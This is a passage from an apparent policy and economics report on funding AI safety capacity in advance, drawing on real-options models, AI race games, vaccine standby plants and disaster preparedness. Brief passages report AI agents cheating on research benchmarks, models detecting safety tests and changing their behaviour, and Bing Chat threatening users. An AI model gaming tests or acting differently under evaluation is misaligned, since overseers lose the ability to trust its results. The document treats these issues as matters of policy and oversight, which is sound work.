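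AI agents have already made some safety research much cheaper. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the ten faults, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computing power for training, while the researchers received $150. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

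The comparison is somewhat biased toward the agents, because they could test and revise their methods while the researchers could not, and because the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Even so, a funder might reasonably ask why anyone should spend years on this kind of research now if agents could do it in a few days after a warning.

Anthropic's 26 percent figure is weaker evidence for waiting than it looks. It covers all the company's AI research, and in a sample week in July only about 6 percent of research computing power went to safety, though Anthropic calls that figure conservative. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of it. Globaia's summary of METR's October assessment of Anthropic likewise reports that AI mainly helps human researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

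### What automated research needs in advance

The agents' success also depended on tests and safeguards that people had built beforehand. Each fault had three to five validated tests, plus one that the operating system kept out of the agents' reach. Monitoring software scanned their code before it ran. Chen and colleagues still detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the test. Without good tests and monitors, cheap agents could produce many methods that only appear to work. Automation therefore lowers the value of finding methods early but raises the value of preparing ways to check them.

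*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that safety research includes important judgements that people tend to get wrong. For example, researchers must decide whether good results on honesty tests mean that a far more capable model will behave well when it could do serious harm. They can't test this directly, because letting the model try would be unsafe. If people reward AI systems for producing convincing research, the remaining mistakes will be the ones that reviewers are least likely to notice. In many sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in safety research a company might already have released a dangerous model by then.

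Many studies by similar agents may also provide less evidence than they seem to. Suppose that each of five tests has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that a shared flaw makes all five miss it, the total chance is at least 10 percent, over 300 times as high. Agents that share weights and training are more likely to share such flaws than human researchers are.

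Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways forward. Researchers could train agents on work that people can check, while learning to predict when the skill carries over to harder judgements, or they could break those judgements into parts that people can check. They report minimal progress so far on training agents to make such judgements reliably, despite considerable effort. A government can't safely leave this problem to the agents, because it needs a solution before it can trust their answers.

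AI's research judgement is improving, which may eventually weaken this argument. In an Anthropic experiment on choosing the next step in real research sessions, Claude's score against human researchers rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But the experiment used human choices as its standard, so it is weak evidence of Claude's judgement on questions people tend to get wrong.

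Supervision also takes staff and computing power. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and the company's screening blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions, or nearly 700 a day, far more than a small team could investigate closely.

Some plans for slowing AI development assume that safety capacity will already exist. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that once automated research crosses a danger threshold, companies should have incentives to move resources into other work, such as making further automation safer (IFP). A company could move computing power quickly, but would waste much of it if nobody had prepared projects and tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that AI companies adopt common limits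 based partly on how well their models predict text. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), companies would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Slow progress on oversight would then delay new models, giving companies a commercial reason to start oversight work early.

### Which capacities last longest

Capacity that soon becomes obsolete can still be worth buying. A test that reveals a dangerous ability this year is useful even if it no longer works next year, but a government gains little by stockpiling such tests. This ranking, from longest-lasting to shortest, is a judgement based on limited evidence.

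| Capacity | Reason for its place | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff and companies' trust | Both remain useful for new models and new dangers | Staff leave within a year or two, or AI judges safety evidence better than they do |
| Legal powers with definitions that an agency can update | They need not depend on one technology | Governments often repeal them, or agencies fail to update them |
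| Secure data centre sites | Buildings, power supplies and vetting procedures can outlast the chips | Expert attackers defeat older designs with new methods |
| Methods for training and overseeing AI | Some work on models several times larger, but one striking result vanished in production | Repeated trials show that methods keep working, or fail, on each new generation of models |
| Test tasks | Models saturated CORE-Bench in 15 months and nearly all of METR's January tasks within weeks | A set of tasks still distinguishes the best models after three years |
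| Fixed thresholds in law | A cheaper training method can bypass them within months | A threshold still covers the most dangerous models after several years |

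## What waiting would teach, and whether rivals allow it

The case for waiting depends on a government knowing more later and still being able to act on it. A government will learn the answers to some questions about AI just by waiting, but others will stay open until somebody pays to answer them. A government also can't decide alone how long to wait, because a competing company or state may release a dangerous system first.

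### Learning that takes time and learning that takes money

A manufacturer can learn next year's steel price by waiting, but a drug company has to run trials to learn whether a new drug works. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, use this difference to explain why American firms cut research much less than equipment and buildings in recessions, when uncertainty rises. Investment in equipment and buildings has a correlation of 0.73 with the ups and downs of private output, compared with 0.45 for research.

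Crouzet and Eberly's model combines Pindyck's two kinds of cost uncertainty in one project. Greater uncertainty speeds up the project if the firm learns about its costs mainly by doing the work, and delays it if those costs depend mainly on outside prices. They acknowledge that research may be steady for other reasons, such as the cost of adjusting it quickly.

A finance ministry will learn next year's chip prices just by waiting, but somebody has to run tests to find out whether a model hides dangerous abilities or whether expert attackers can break into a secure data centre.

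Accidents happen without public spending, but people learn little from them if nobody investigates and publishes the results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Bing Chat, which Microsoft announced in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users, and that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. The paper also quotes legal advice that an engineer's written warning may help the other side in court, which gives companies a reason not to record dangers. Governments can be secretive too. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating leading AI models but was not releasing it.

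Years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Suppose engineers had thought at the start that there was a 50 percent chance of a fatal flaw, and that such a flaw would destroy one launch in ten. Nine successes would have lowered that probability only to 28 percent.

### When the news is due

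Drazen and Sakellaris (1999), in *News About News*, distinguish good news about a project, which encourages firms to invest, from "good news about news", a sign that information may arrive sooner. The second kind discourages investment because firms may not have to wait as long for the information.

The numerical example shows the same effect if a scientific study will reveal whether the danger is real. Suppose that building is instant and that a real danger would strike at a random time, on average five years from now. Building now is worth 8, as before. Waiting T years for the study is worth 15 × exp(−T/5), because the danger may strike before the study ends.

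| Years until the study reports | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | Wait |
| 2 | 10.1 | Wait |
| 3 | 8.2 | Wait |
| 4 | 6.7 | Build now |

If the researchers bring their report forward from year four to year two, the government should wait instead of building, and the value of its best plan rises from 8 to 10.1. Drazen and Sakellaris likewise find that early information makes an irreversible project more valuable to a risk-neutral investor.

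The government loses out if the study is late. Suppose it waits two years, hears nothing, and then waits another two. It ends up with the plan worth 6.7, although each delay looked sensible at the time. After two quiet years, the probability of danger would have fallen to 22 percent, so building would be worth 3.4 and waiting two more years for a report would be worth 7.5. Officials who expect the science to be clearer in two years should therefore be able to name the research that will clarify it.

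### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" over when to act. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI raised the same dilemma, warning that governments may get clear evidence only when they can no longer use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

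Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it makes rules. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues replied that too high a standard can stop anyone from gathering the evidence. They distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, for example, a government can ban an ingredient or merely require a nutrition label. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing the AI equivalent of a ban, but consider it a reason to introduce the equivalent of labels, which would supply the missing facts.

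They list 15 measures of this sort, including public test institutes, registration of leading models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine and parts of five more, while Britain had only its test institute.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". They criticise five of Bommasani's co-authors for not disclosing ties to companies that regulation might affect. These are reasons to examine such calls carefully, but an industry can misuse an argument that is sound in other cases.

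The two groups have since moved closer. By July 2025 Bommasani's group had grown to twenty members, listed their company ties, and, like the other group, cited the tobacco industry as a warning. It wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. It also suggested deciding in advance how to respond to particular evidence, so that people who disagree about when it will appear can still agree on what to do.

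The two groups still disagree about thresholds. Casper and colleagues defend reporting rules that apply above a certain training cost or amount of computing power, because at worst the rules would create some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani's group warns against relying on such figures alone.

Both groups support public institutes that test AI, and lack of evidence is a poor reason to postpone one. In the example, suppose an institute costs 3 and brings the answer forward from year four to year one. The government's best plan is then worth 12.3 − 3, or 9.3, instead of 8. A second government in the same position that gets the results free gains 4.3, while the one that paid gains 1.3, so each would prefer the other to pay. If the institute cost 5, neither would build it alone, although together they would gain 8.6 from its results.

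### Tests that models recognise

A government can pay for a test and still learn little from it. Models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report. OpenAI has said its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a news summary on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. In November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than before, in a document that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

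Suppose a test exposes 80 percent of dangerous systems, never gives a false alarm, and is the last evidence the government will get before it must decide whether to build. If the test finds nothing, the probability of danger falls from 30 percent to 8 percent. That is below the one in six needed to justify building, so the government builds only if the test finds something. This plan is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 50, or 12.

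If dangerous systems recognise half the tests and behave well in them, testing exposes only 40 percent of those systems. A clean result then leaves the probability of danger at 20 percent, so the government should build regardless of the result. The plan is worth 8, the same as building without a test. In this example, testing becomes worthless once dangerous systems recognise a third of the tests.

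Attack tests on a secure data centre don't have this problem. Records of what models do in ordinary use should be less affected by it, which is a reason to fund incident reporting and monitoring as well as tests. But Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that monitoring is improving too slowly compared with the models, AIAIAI.FYI reports.

### How rivals shorten the wait

Even if a government could learn something useful by waiting, its rivals might not give it time. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, says that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but describe themselves as locked in a race to make them more powerful.

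Ordinary competition already reduces the value of waiting. In *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, Mason and Weeds (2003) consider two firms that can each make an irreversible investment. If one firm waits for the ideal moment, the other can invest just before then. This pushes the first investment earlier, until investing first is worth no more than investing second.

Suppose the project costs 100, the interest rate is 4 percent, volatility is 20 percent, and income has no expected growth. In McDonald and Siegel's model, a firm without rivals should wait until the project is worth 200. If a rival may follow, and each firm would then earn half of what the first had earned alone, Mason and Weeds' formula implies that the first firm will invest when the project is worth 133. If the second firm to invest would earn nothing, the first will invest at 100, as soon as the project covers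 its cost.

They also show that more uncertainty can make the first firm invest even sooner. In the case they examine most closely, however, this happens only if the second firm's arrival increases the first one's income, as when a second shop attracts more customers to a street. In a race for a single prize, a rival's arrival has no such benefit.

### When everyone shares the loss

A firm in Mason and Weeds's model can always stay out and lose nothing, but a country that stays out of an AI race can still suffer if its rival's system causes a catastrophe. A model published in December 2025 adds this shared risk to real options theory. In it, two rivals can deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks).

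Deploying it costs I. The system is safe with probability π, and the first side to deploy then wins a prize V. If the system is unsafe, both sides lose D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The gain from going first is the difference between the two, πV − I. The expected loss is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels. With π = 0.8, V = 100 and I = 10, the results are:

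| Loss to each side, D | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy first | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | −10 | 70 |
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| 5,000 | −930 | −1,000 | 70 |

In the last two rows, each side rushes to deploy a system that it expects will do it more harm than good, because letting the rival deploy would be worse. A planner who cared about both sides would deploy only if D were below 175.

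The model therefore predicts that warning shots will not slow the race. An incident that convinces everyone a catastrophe would be ten times worse than they had thought changes only D. If each side trusts its own system more than its rival's, the incident may even speed up the race. A side that thinks its rival's system has a 0.7 chance of being safe gains 120 from going first if D is 500, and 570 if D is 5,000.

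Two proposed remedies would change the payoffs in the model. Developers could deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, or they could agree to share the prize. The deposit would have to be twice D for developers to make the same choice as the planner. Nobody could pay that much if the risk were a global catastrophe, though it might be possible for a smaller disaster. The scheme also needs an organisation that can judge whether an AI system is safe, so somebody must build that safety capacity first.

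### Where the loss stops cancelling

The prediction about warning shots assumes, among other things, that the winner takes everything. If the side that came second received a quarter of the prize, the gain from going first would fall from 70 to 30, and with a share above about 44 percent the gain would disappear. Several companies sell leading AI models today, so coming second still has value, though that could change if one company gained a decisive lead.

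The comparison also assumes that the rival will deploy. If neither side deploys, both get zero. With D at 50, each side would still want to deploy, because going first is worth 60. With D at 500, going first is worth −30, so a side that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. A warning shot that raises D from 50 to 500 therefore makes an agreement possible, if each side can check what the other is doing. The December 2025 model predicts that reliable checks would calm the race while neither side is close to deployment, but that a side about to lose might still rush out an unsafe system.

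In the model, the system is also equally likely to be safe whether a side deploys now or lets its rival go first. But if the rival needs another year, safety research that year might raise π from 0.8 to 0.85. Letting the rival go first would then be better if D exceeded 1,400, so a large enough shared loss would slow the race.

The result holds even if the two sides would lose different amounts, because each compares only its own payoffs. The loss no longer cancels out if its size depends on who deploys. For example, an accident might do half as much damage to the other country as to the one where it happens. With D at 1,000, going first would then be worth −130 and letting the rival go first would be worth −100, so holding back would be better.

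Finally, a warning shot may show that AI systems are less reliable than people thought, and more harmful when they fail. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the gain from going first would fall from 70 to 40. That drop might not stop a race for a prize of 100, but it could stop one for a smaller prize.

### What a government can do during the race

A government can pay for safety capacity without asking its companies to slow down. The shared loss, D, cancels out when a side decides whether to deploy first, but it still matters when a government decides whether to pay for protection. Suppose a way of containing dangerous systems would halve D, whoever deployed them. It would be worth 50 to each side if D were 500, and 500 if D were 5,000. The gain from going first would be 70 in both cases. So even a warning shot that doesn't slow the race can be a good reason to spend more on containment.

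Capacity that makes only a country's own systems safer is less useful, because a rival may deploy first. Such capacity also makes going first more attractive. If it raised the country's π from 0.8 to 0.9 while its rival's stayed at 0.8, the country's gain from deploying first would rise from 70 to 80.

The race also leaves less time to wait for information. In the earlier example, waiting two years for a study was worth 10.1 when the harm would come after five years on average. If competition cut that average to two and a half years, waiting would be worth only 6.7, while building now would still be worth 8. A government that can't slow its rivals therefore has less reason to postpone building.

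Research that takes years to produce results is a partial exception. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) studies competitors who each try to make a discovery but learn only after a delay whether they have succeeded. If the delay is long, some competitors stay out for a while, because an earlier attempt may already have succeeded without anyone knowing. A single agency that funds all the attempts invests the same total amount but has less reason to hurry, because it can invest later and wants to avoid paying for the same discovery twice. A public funder of safety research benefits whichever team succeeds, so if there is enough time before the danger arrives, it can wait for the first team's results before paying another to try the same method.

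## How standby capacity has performed in vaccine manufacturing

Vaccine manufacturing shows how paying for capacity before it is needed works in practice. The United States began paying for three standby centres in 2012, and COVID-19 tested their readiness. The European Union signed contracts to reserve factory space in 2023.

Besides equipment, a vaccine plant on standby needs its own regulatory approval and technicians who have learned to get good yields by working in that building. It also needs supplies, such as glass vials, that run short when every country wants them at once. Regular production keeps all of this in working order and reveals faults before an emergency.

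### What early vaccine capacity is worth

*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimated the value of building more vaccine factories in the middle of the pandemic. It assumed that COVID-19 was costing the world $1 trillion a month and that existing plants could make 3 billion courses a year, where a course is all the doses one person needs. Plants for another billion courses a year would avert losses of $989 billion if they opened in April 2021, but only $576 billion if they opened in July. A three-month delay would therefore reduce their value by about two-fifths.

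Manufacturers charged $6 to $40 per course of vaccine and usually received nothing extra for early delivery, so a company could save money by building a small plant and filling its orders slowly. Castillo and colleagues therefore recommended that governments pay for capacity directly instead of only ordering doses.

In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) asked whether the world should pay to prepare for the next pandemic without knowing when it will come. They used records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate how deadly pandemics are, and the past 20 years to estimate how often they arrive. They estimate that a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 has about a 1 percent chance of starting in any year. Their programme would respond to any pandemic at least half that severe, and their formula gives such a pandemic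 about a 1.5 percent chance each year.

The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year to maintain. It would add capacity for 24 billion courses a year, with the aim of vaccinating 70 percent of the world within six months. The programme needs this much capacity because most of it would start out making vaccines that fail. Glennerster and colleagues assume that 30 percent would be making a successful vaccine from the beginning, and that another 40 percent could switch to one after two to six months.

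They compare this with a world that waits but then reacts quickly, building as many plants as it can before the vaccine trials have finished. These are the present values up to the end of the next significant pandemic, in billions of dollars:

| | Build in advance | Wait for the pandemic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, after rental income | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Expected benefit | 785 | 246 | 539 |
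| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

The benefit comes from finishing vaccination about seven months sooner. The result depends far more on the large losses pandemics cause than on the price of factories. Halving the probability of a pandemic reduces the gain to $293 billion, and waiting is better only if the probability is about 20 times lower. A programme half the size would still gain $303 billion, so the first $30 billion of spending produces more of the gain than the second.

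The estimate assumes that governments can recover 70 percent of the plants' cost by renting them to drug companies between pandemics. If nobody rented them, the paper's formulas imply that the expected cost would rise from $50 billion to about $153 billion. The gain would fall to about $400 billion, so the programme would still be worthwhile.

Standby plants with no tenants would break even with only about a 27 percent chance of working when needed, provided that a failure left the world no worse off than if it had waited to build. But a government that relies on a faulty plant may lose time and materials that it could have used elsewhere.

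### The American centres

The American programme followed the 2009 flu pandemic, when vaccines became widely available only after the virus had spread. In 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) chose three partners: Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, Texas A&M University, and a Novartis plant in North Carolina that later passed to CSL Seqirus. The department's preparedness office (ASPR 2012) put the government's share of the contracts at about $400 million. The centres had to be able to supply 50 million doses of flu vaccine within four months of a pandemic. Between emergencies, they were supposed to help other companies develop and make medicines.

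The centres received little of that work, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Before COVID-19 the government placed six orders totalling $33 million, or about $4 million a year. Officials said keeping one facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. In 2018 an internal review found that two of the centres were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7 percent. The North Carolina plant, which never received an order, left the programme that year.

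Drug companies were reluctant to use the centres because they feared that the government would displace their products in an emergency, and because the centres had no record of making approved medicines. BARDA, the HHS agency in charge, also avoided officially declaring centres ready to provide development services, because it would then have owed them fees that it could not pay. Its officials told GAO that they found it hard to judge an idle plant.

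In May 2020 the government gave Emergent a $628 million contract to reserve space for COVID-19 vaccines. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022) reports that inspectors had already found untrained staff and poor protection against contamination at Emergent's plant in April. In June the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Emergent it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production. Emergent started production anyway in late July, with many temporary workers who had little or no pharmaceutical experience.

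Emergent made the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines in the same plant. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson discovered that material from AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of its own. A month earlier, Emergent employees had removed warning tags from two containers about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant. The government halted production from April to July and ended the contract in November.

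Restarting Emergent's plant did not solve its problems. In August 2022 the House committees raised their count of wasted doses to 525 million, including 135 million made after the restart (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022)). The FDA did release more than 180 million doses made before the halt, but GAO reported that none of the centres could reliably make vaccines on the scale the programme had promised.

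Underuse and bad management both contributed, and three centres are too few to separate their effects. Emergent was to blame for concealing faults, but auditors also found poor record-keeping and other quality problems at Texas A&M's main subcontractor, which suggests that the problems were not limited to one company. Before the pandemic, both centres had made only small batches for uses such as clinical trials. BARDA officials said this experience did not necessarily prepare them for mass production.

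HHS planned to replace the programme with BioMaP, a consortium of companies that would keep their skills up through ordinary commercial work. BioMaP was meant to make enough vaccine for every American within 130 days of a threat being identified. In early 2023 it had no dedicated funding, and BARDA had recently reported having only half the contracting staff it needed. In 2026 the Texas A&M CIADM still described the decision to found the original programme on its website as "an important success for the nation and for Texas".

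### The European reserve

The EU reserved space in factories that vaccine companies already ran. Its scheme, EU FAB, began with a call for bids in 2022. HaDEA, the EU agency that manages the contracts, named four contractors, including Pfizer, in its announcement *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023). Together they reserve capacity for 325 million doses a year, using three vaccine technologies. They must keep their equipment up to date, train staff and monitor their supplies. In a 2025 presentation for the EU's health emergency authority, Philipp called the network "ever-warm".

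Official documents differ on the price. HaDEA (2022) gave a budget of €160 million a year, while a European Commission factsheet (2022) called the same sum the overall budget. If the €160 million is a yearly fee, the EU pays about 49 cents a year for each dose it could order.

The announcement promises a rapid start but no fixed response time. Purchase contracts signed during an emergency would set the delivery dates. At two doses per person, the reserved plants could vaccinate about 160 million people a year, just over a third of the EU's population. That is far slower than the six months in Glennerster and colleagues' programme, although the EU could also buy from other plants.

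EU FAB production starts after the EU recognises a public health emergency and the European Commission then decides to buy vaccines and activate the contracts. The EU had never activated its broader emergency framework for medical supplies when the Commission's *Review of the implementation of the operations* was published in March 2025. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors criticised the Commission for having no plans to test its pandemic purchasing system with simulations.

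The EU FAB network has continued to grow. One member, Bilthoven Biologicals, has opened new pandemic facilities that took 12 months to complete, according to the European Commission. Germany also has its own contracts with vaccine makers, and the officials who oversee them met their EU counterparts in December 2025 to discuss future preparations (Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, 2025). But completing a facility quickly does not prove that a company can deliver safe doses quickly, and EU FAB has not yet faced a pandemic like the one that exposed the American centres' weaknesses.

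### Lessons for AI safety capacity

The biggest difference is that a vaccine plant's managers know in advance that they will have to make large numbers of identical doses to a standard that a regulator can check. They do not know which virus will come or which technology will work against it, but a government can fund several technologies. Glennerster and colleagues assume an 80 percent chance that at least one will succeed.

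An AI emergency might involve a stolen model, a wave of cyberattacks, a biological weapon or agents that evade human control. Some of these have fairly clear remedies. For example, a secure data centre has to keep thieves out, and expert attackers can test whether it does. But nobody yet has a proven method for controlling AI that is much more capable than people, so paying to keep facilities on standby for that purpose would be like reserving vaccine plants before anyone knew whether vaccination worked.

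The economic estimates don't apply to AI safety either, because they rest on centuries of outbreak data and AI has no comparable record. A government therefore can't use the $504 billion gain to work out how much it should spend on AI safety. The American centres are more useful as evidence of what can go wrong after a government has decided to pay for standby capacity.

The vaccine cases show the value of routine work. A test institute gets such work by examining each new AI model, and a secure data centre could get it by handling confidential government computing. But this work must resemble what the emergency will require. Making small batches did not prepare the American centres for mass production, and testing one chatbot at a time may not prepare investigators to reconstruct what 1,200 cooperating agents did, as METR had to after the Hugging Face break-in. AI also changes faster than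 vaccine production, so staff who practise on this year's systems could still be unprepared for next year's. However, AI capacity is usually easier to free in an emergency, because pausing a university's computing job is simpler than clearing another company's medicine out of a factory.

Governments also need to test readiness and act on the results. Inspectors identified many of Emergent's faults before production began, but Robert Kadlec, the senior official responsible for preparedness, told House investigators that nobody had informed him of the April findings before the government awarded the contract. For AI, a government might give a test institute an unfamiliar model with a hidden dangerous behaviour and measure how long its staff take to find it. Such exercises would be harder to interpret than those for vaccines, because there is no agreed standard for a safe advanced model and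 some models behave differently when they detect a test.

In the numerical example, the first stage that left six months of work was worth 9.9, assuming the finished capacity would always work. If the other plans remain perfectly reliable, staging is worse than building everything now when the staged capacity's chance of working is below about 86 percent, and worse than waiting when it is below about 53 percent. Exercises that raised that chance from 50 to 90 percent would add 5.6 to the value of the first stage, so they would be worthwhile even if they cost more than the first stage.

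Standby capacity also needs steady funding, which for AI would go mostly to salaries, replacement chips and new tests. An agency that must pay fees as soon as it certifies a facility has a reason not to certify it, as BARDA's conduct showed. A separate body should therefore judge whether AI facilities are ready.

Total upkeep could be a smaller multiple of the building cost for AI equipment than for vaccine plants. Glennerster and colleagues assume that vaccine plants lose 8 percent of their value a year. With a 1.5 percent yearly chance of a significant pandemic, the average wait is about 65 years, and upkeep over that time would total roughly five times the building cost before discounting. AI equipment might lose 30 percent a year, but if the danger is likely to arrive or fade within five years, upkeep would total only one and a half times the building cost, which a government could more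 easily commit at the start.

Finally, somebody must have clear authority to activate the capacity. Under EU FAB, the Commission decides once the EU has recognised an emergency. A government could similarly name a minister who may call up Winter and Bullock's reserve corps after a serious incident or a specified test result. An AI emergency would be harder to recognise, because laboratories in many countries can confirm a new virus, whereas an AI company may hold the only evidence that a model is dangerous.

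The threshold can therefore be low for actions that are easy to reverse. Calling up 20 experts for two weeks over a false alarm would take up a combined 40 weeks of their time and give them practice. Shutting down an AI service that hospitals use would do more damage if the alarm were false, so the government should require stronger evidence before doing it.

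## Why governments underinvest in preparedness

Standby capacity is only useful if a government pays for it in advance and acts when the warning comes. Natural disasters provide better evidence on both points than AI does, because American researchers have measured the return on preparedness spending and how voters treat the politicians who fund it.

### What preparedness returns

The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020), which summarises a study from December 2019, estimates how much future loss Americans avoid by spending on protection against floods, storms, earthquakes and wildfires. Its national averages are:

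| Measure | Benefit | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting modern building codes | $13 billion a year | $1 billion a year | 11:1 |
| Building to a higher standard than the code | $16 billion a year | $4 billion a year | 4:1 |
| Strengthening existing buildings | $2,200 billion | $520 billion | 4:1 |
| Strengthening utilities and transport links | $2.5 billion | $0.6 billion | 4:1 |
| Federal grants for protective projects | $160 billion | $27 billion | 6:1 |

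The original study put the ratio at 4:1 for Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) grants, according to PreventionWeb's *National Institute of Building Sciences issues new report*.

Each ratio divides the present value of the losses that a measure should prevent by the cost of the measure. Engineers can't observe damage that never happened, so they model how often floods of each size will come and how much harm each would do with and without protection. Suppose a flood wall costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of damage in a flood that has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. On average it saves $250,000 a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 50 years of those savings are worth $6.4 million today, so the ratio is 6.4. At 7 percent, it is about 3.5.

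These ratios probably overstate what a government would gain by spending more. Officials try to fund the best projects first. If they have funded five equally expensive projects that return $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 per dollar, the average return is $6, but the next project may return less than $2. The ratio will also be too high if the engineers overestimate how often floods will come, and by the same proportion.

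Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, used recorded damage instead of modelled losses. They combined US county data on federal spending, disaster damage and presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. When preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1 percent higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105 percent lower. Nationally, that 1 percent would have cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Including damage prevented in later cycles, with 4 percent interest and 6 percent depreciation a year, raised the figure to about $15.

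The $7.37 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly $1.60 to $13. Healy and Malhotra also accept that the best project the government had not yet funded would return somewhat less than the average. But even the low end of the range exceeds the cost, and the government was spending very little on preparedness, an average of $195 million a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief.

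### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra then examined whether relief or preparedness spending won votes for the president's party. They compared each county's results across elections and allowed for national swings. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect. The estimate was slightly negative, and its confidence interval rules out a gain even a fifth as large as the one from relief.

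Voters rewarded only relief that reached individuals directly, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Relief that was spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect on their votes.

Federal spending followed a similar pattern. Counties that suffered more damage received more relief, and so did counties that had voted for the president's party. Preparedness spending did not rise significantly with either damage or support for the president's party. Its weak relationship with damage suggests that an ordinary disaster does not prompt governments to prepare for the next one, which gives some reason to doubt that they would start preparing after a warning.

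### Evidence that voters want prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, disagree with Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that voters "seem interested only in the cure". They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69 percent would give prevention priority over relief, while 20 percent preferred relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first. A second survey in 2023, after the pandemic had faded from the news, gave similar results, though support for more spending on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points.

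Gilens and colleagues also asked people to judge an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Some versions had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had refused to. Spending more on prevention raised support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

State ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness offer a way to check whether people vote as they answer surveys. A search covering 1990 to 2022 found 11 that legislatures had put on general election ballots. Voters approved nine of them, or 82 percent, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. Eleven measures are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, since one more defeat would have put the approval rate below the average, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters don't care.

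Bechtel and Mannino (2021) give a more mixed picture in *Ready When the Big One Comes*. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Participants given no further information allocated a median of $48 million and an average of $44.4 million to preparedness. Others first read that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They allocated $5.25 million more on average, an increase of about 12 percent, which is modest given the size of the claimed savings.

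In a second experiment, participants considered a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Average support was 63 on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $14 million, and less than five points higher when it cost $2 million. Bechtel and Mannino set out to explain opposition to preparedness, but Gilens and colleagues read the same results as evidence of support, because the median person wanted preparedness to get a far larger share than the government gives it.

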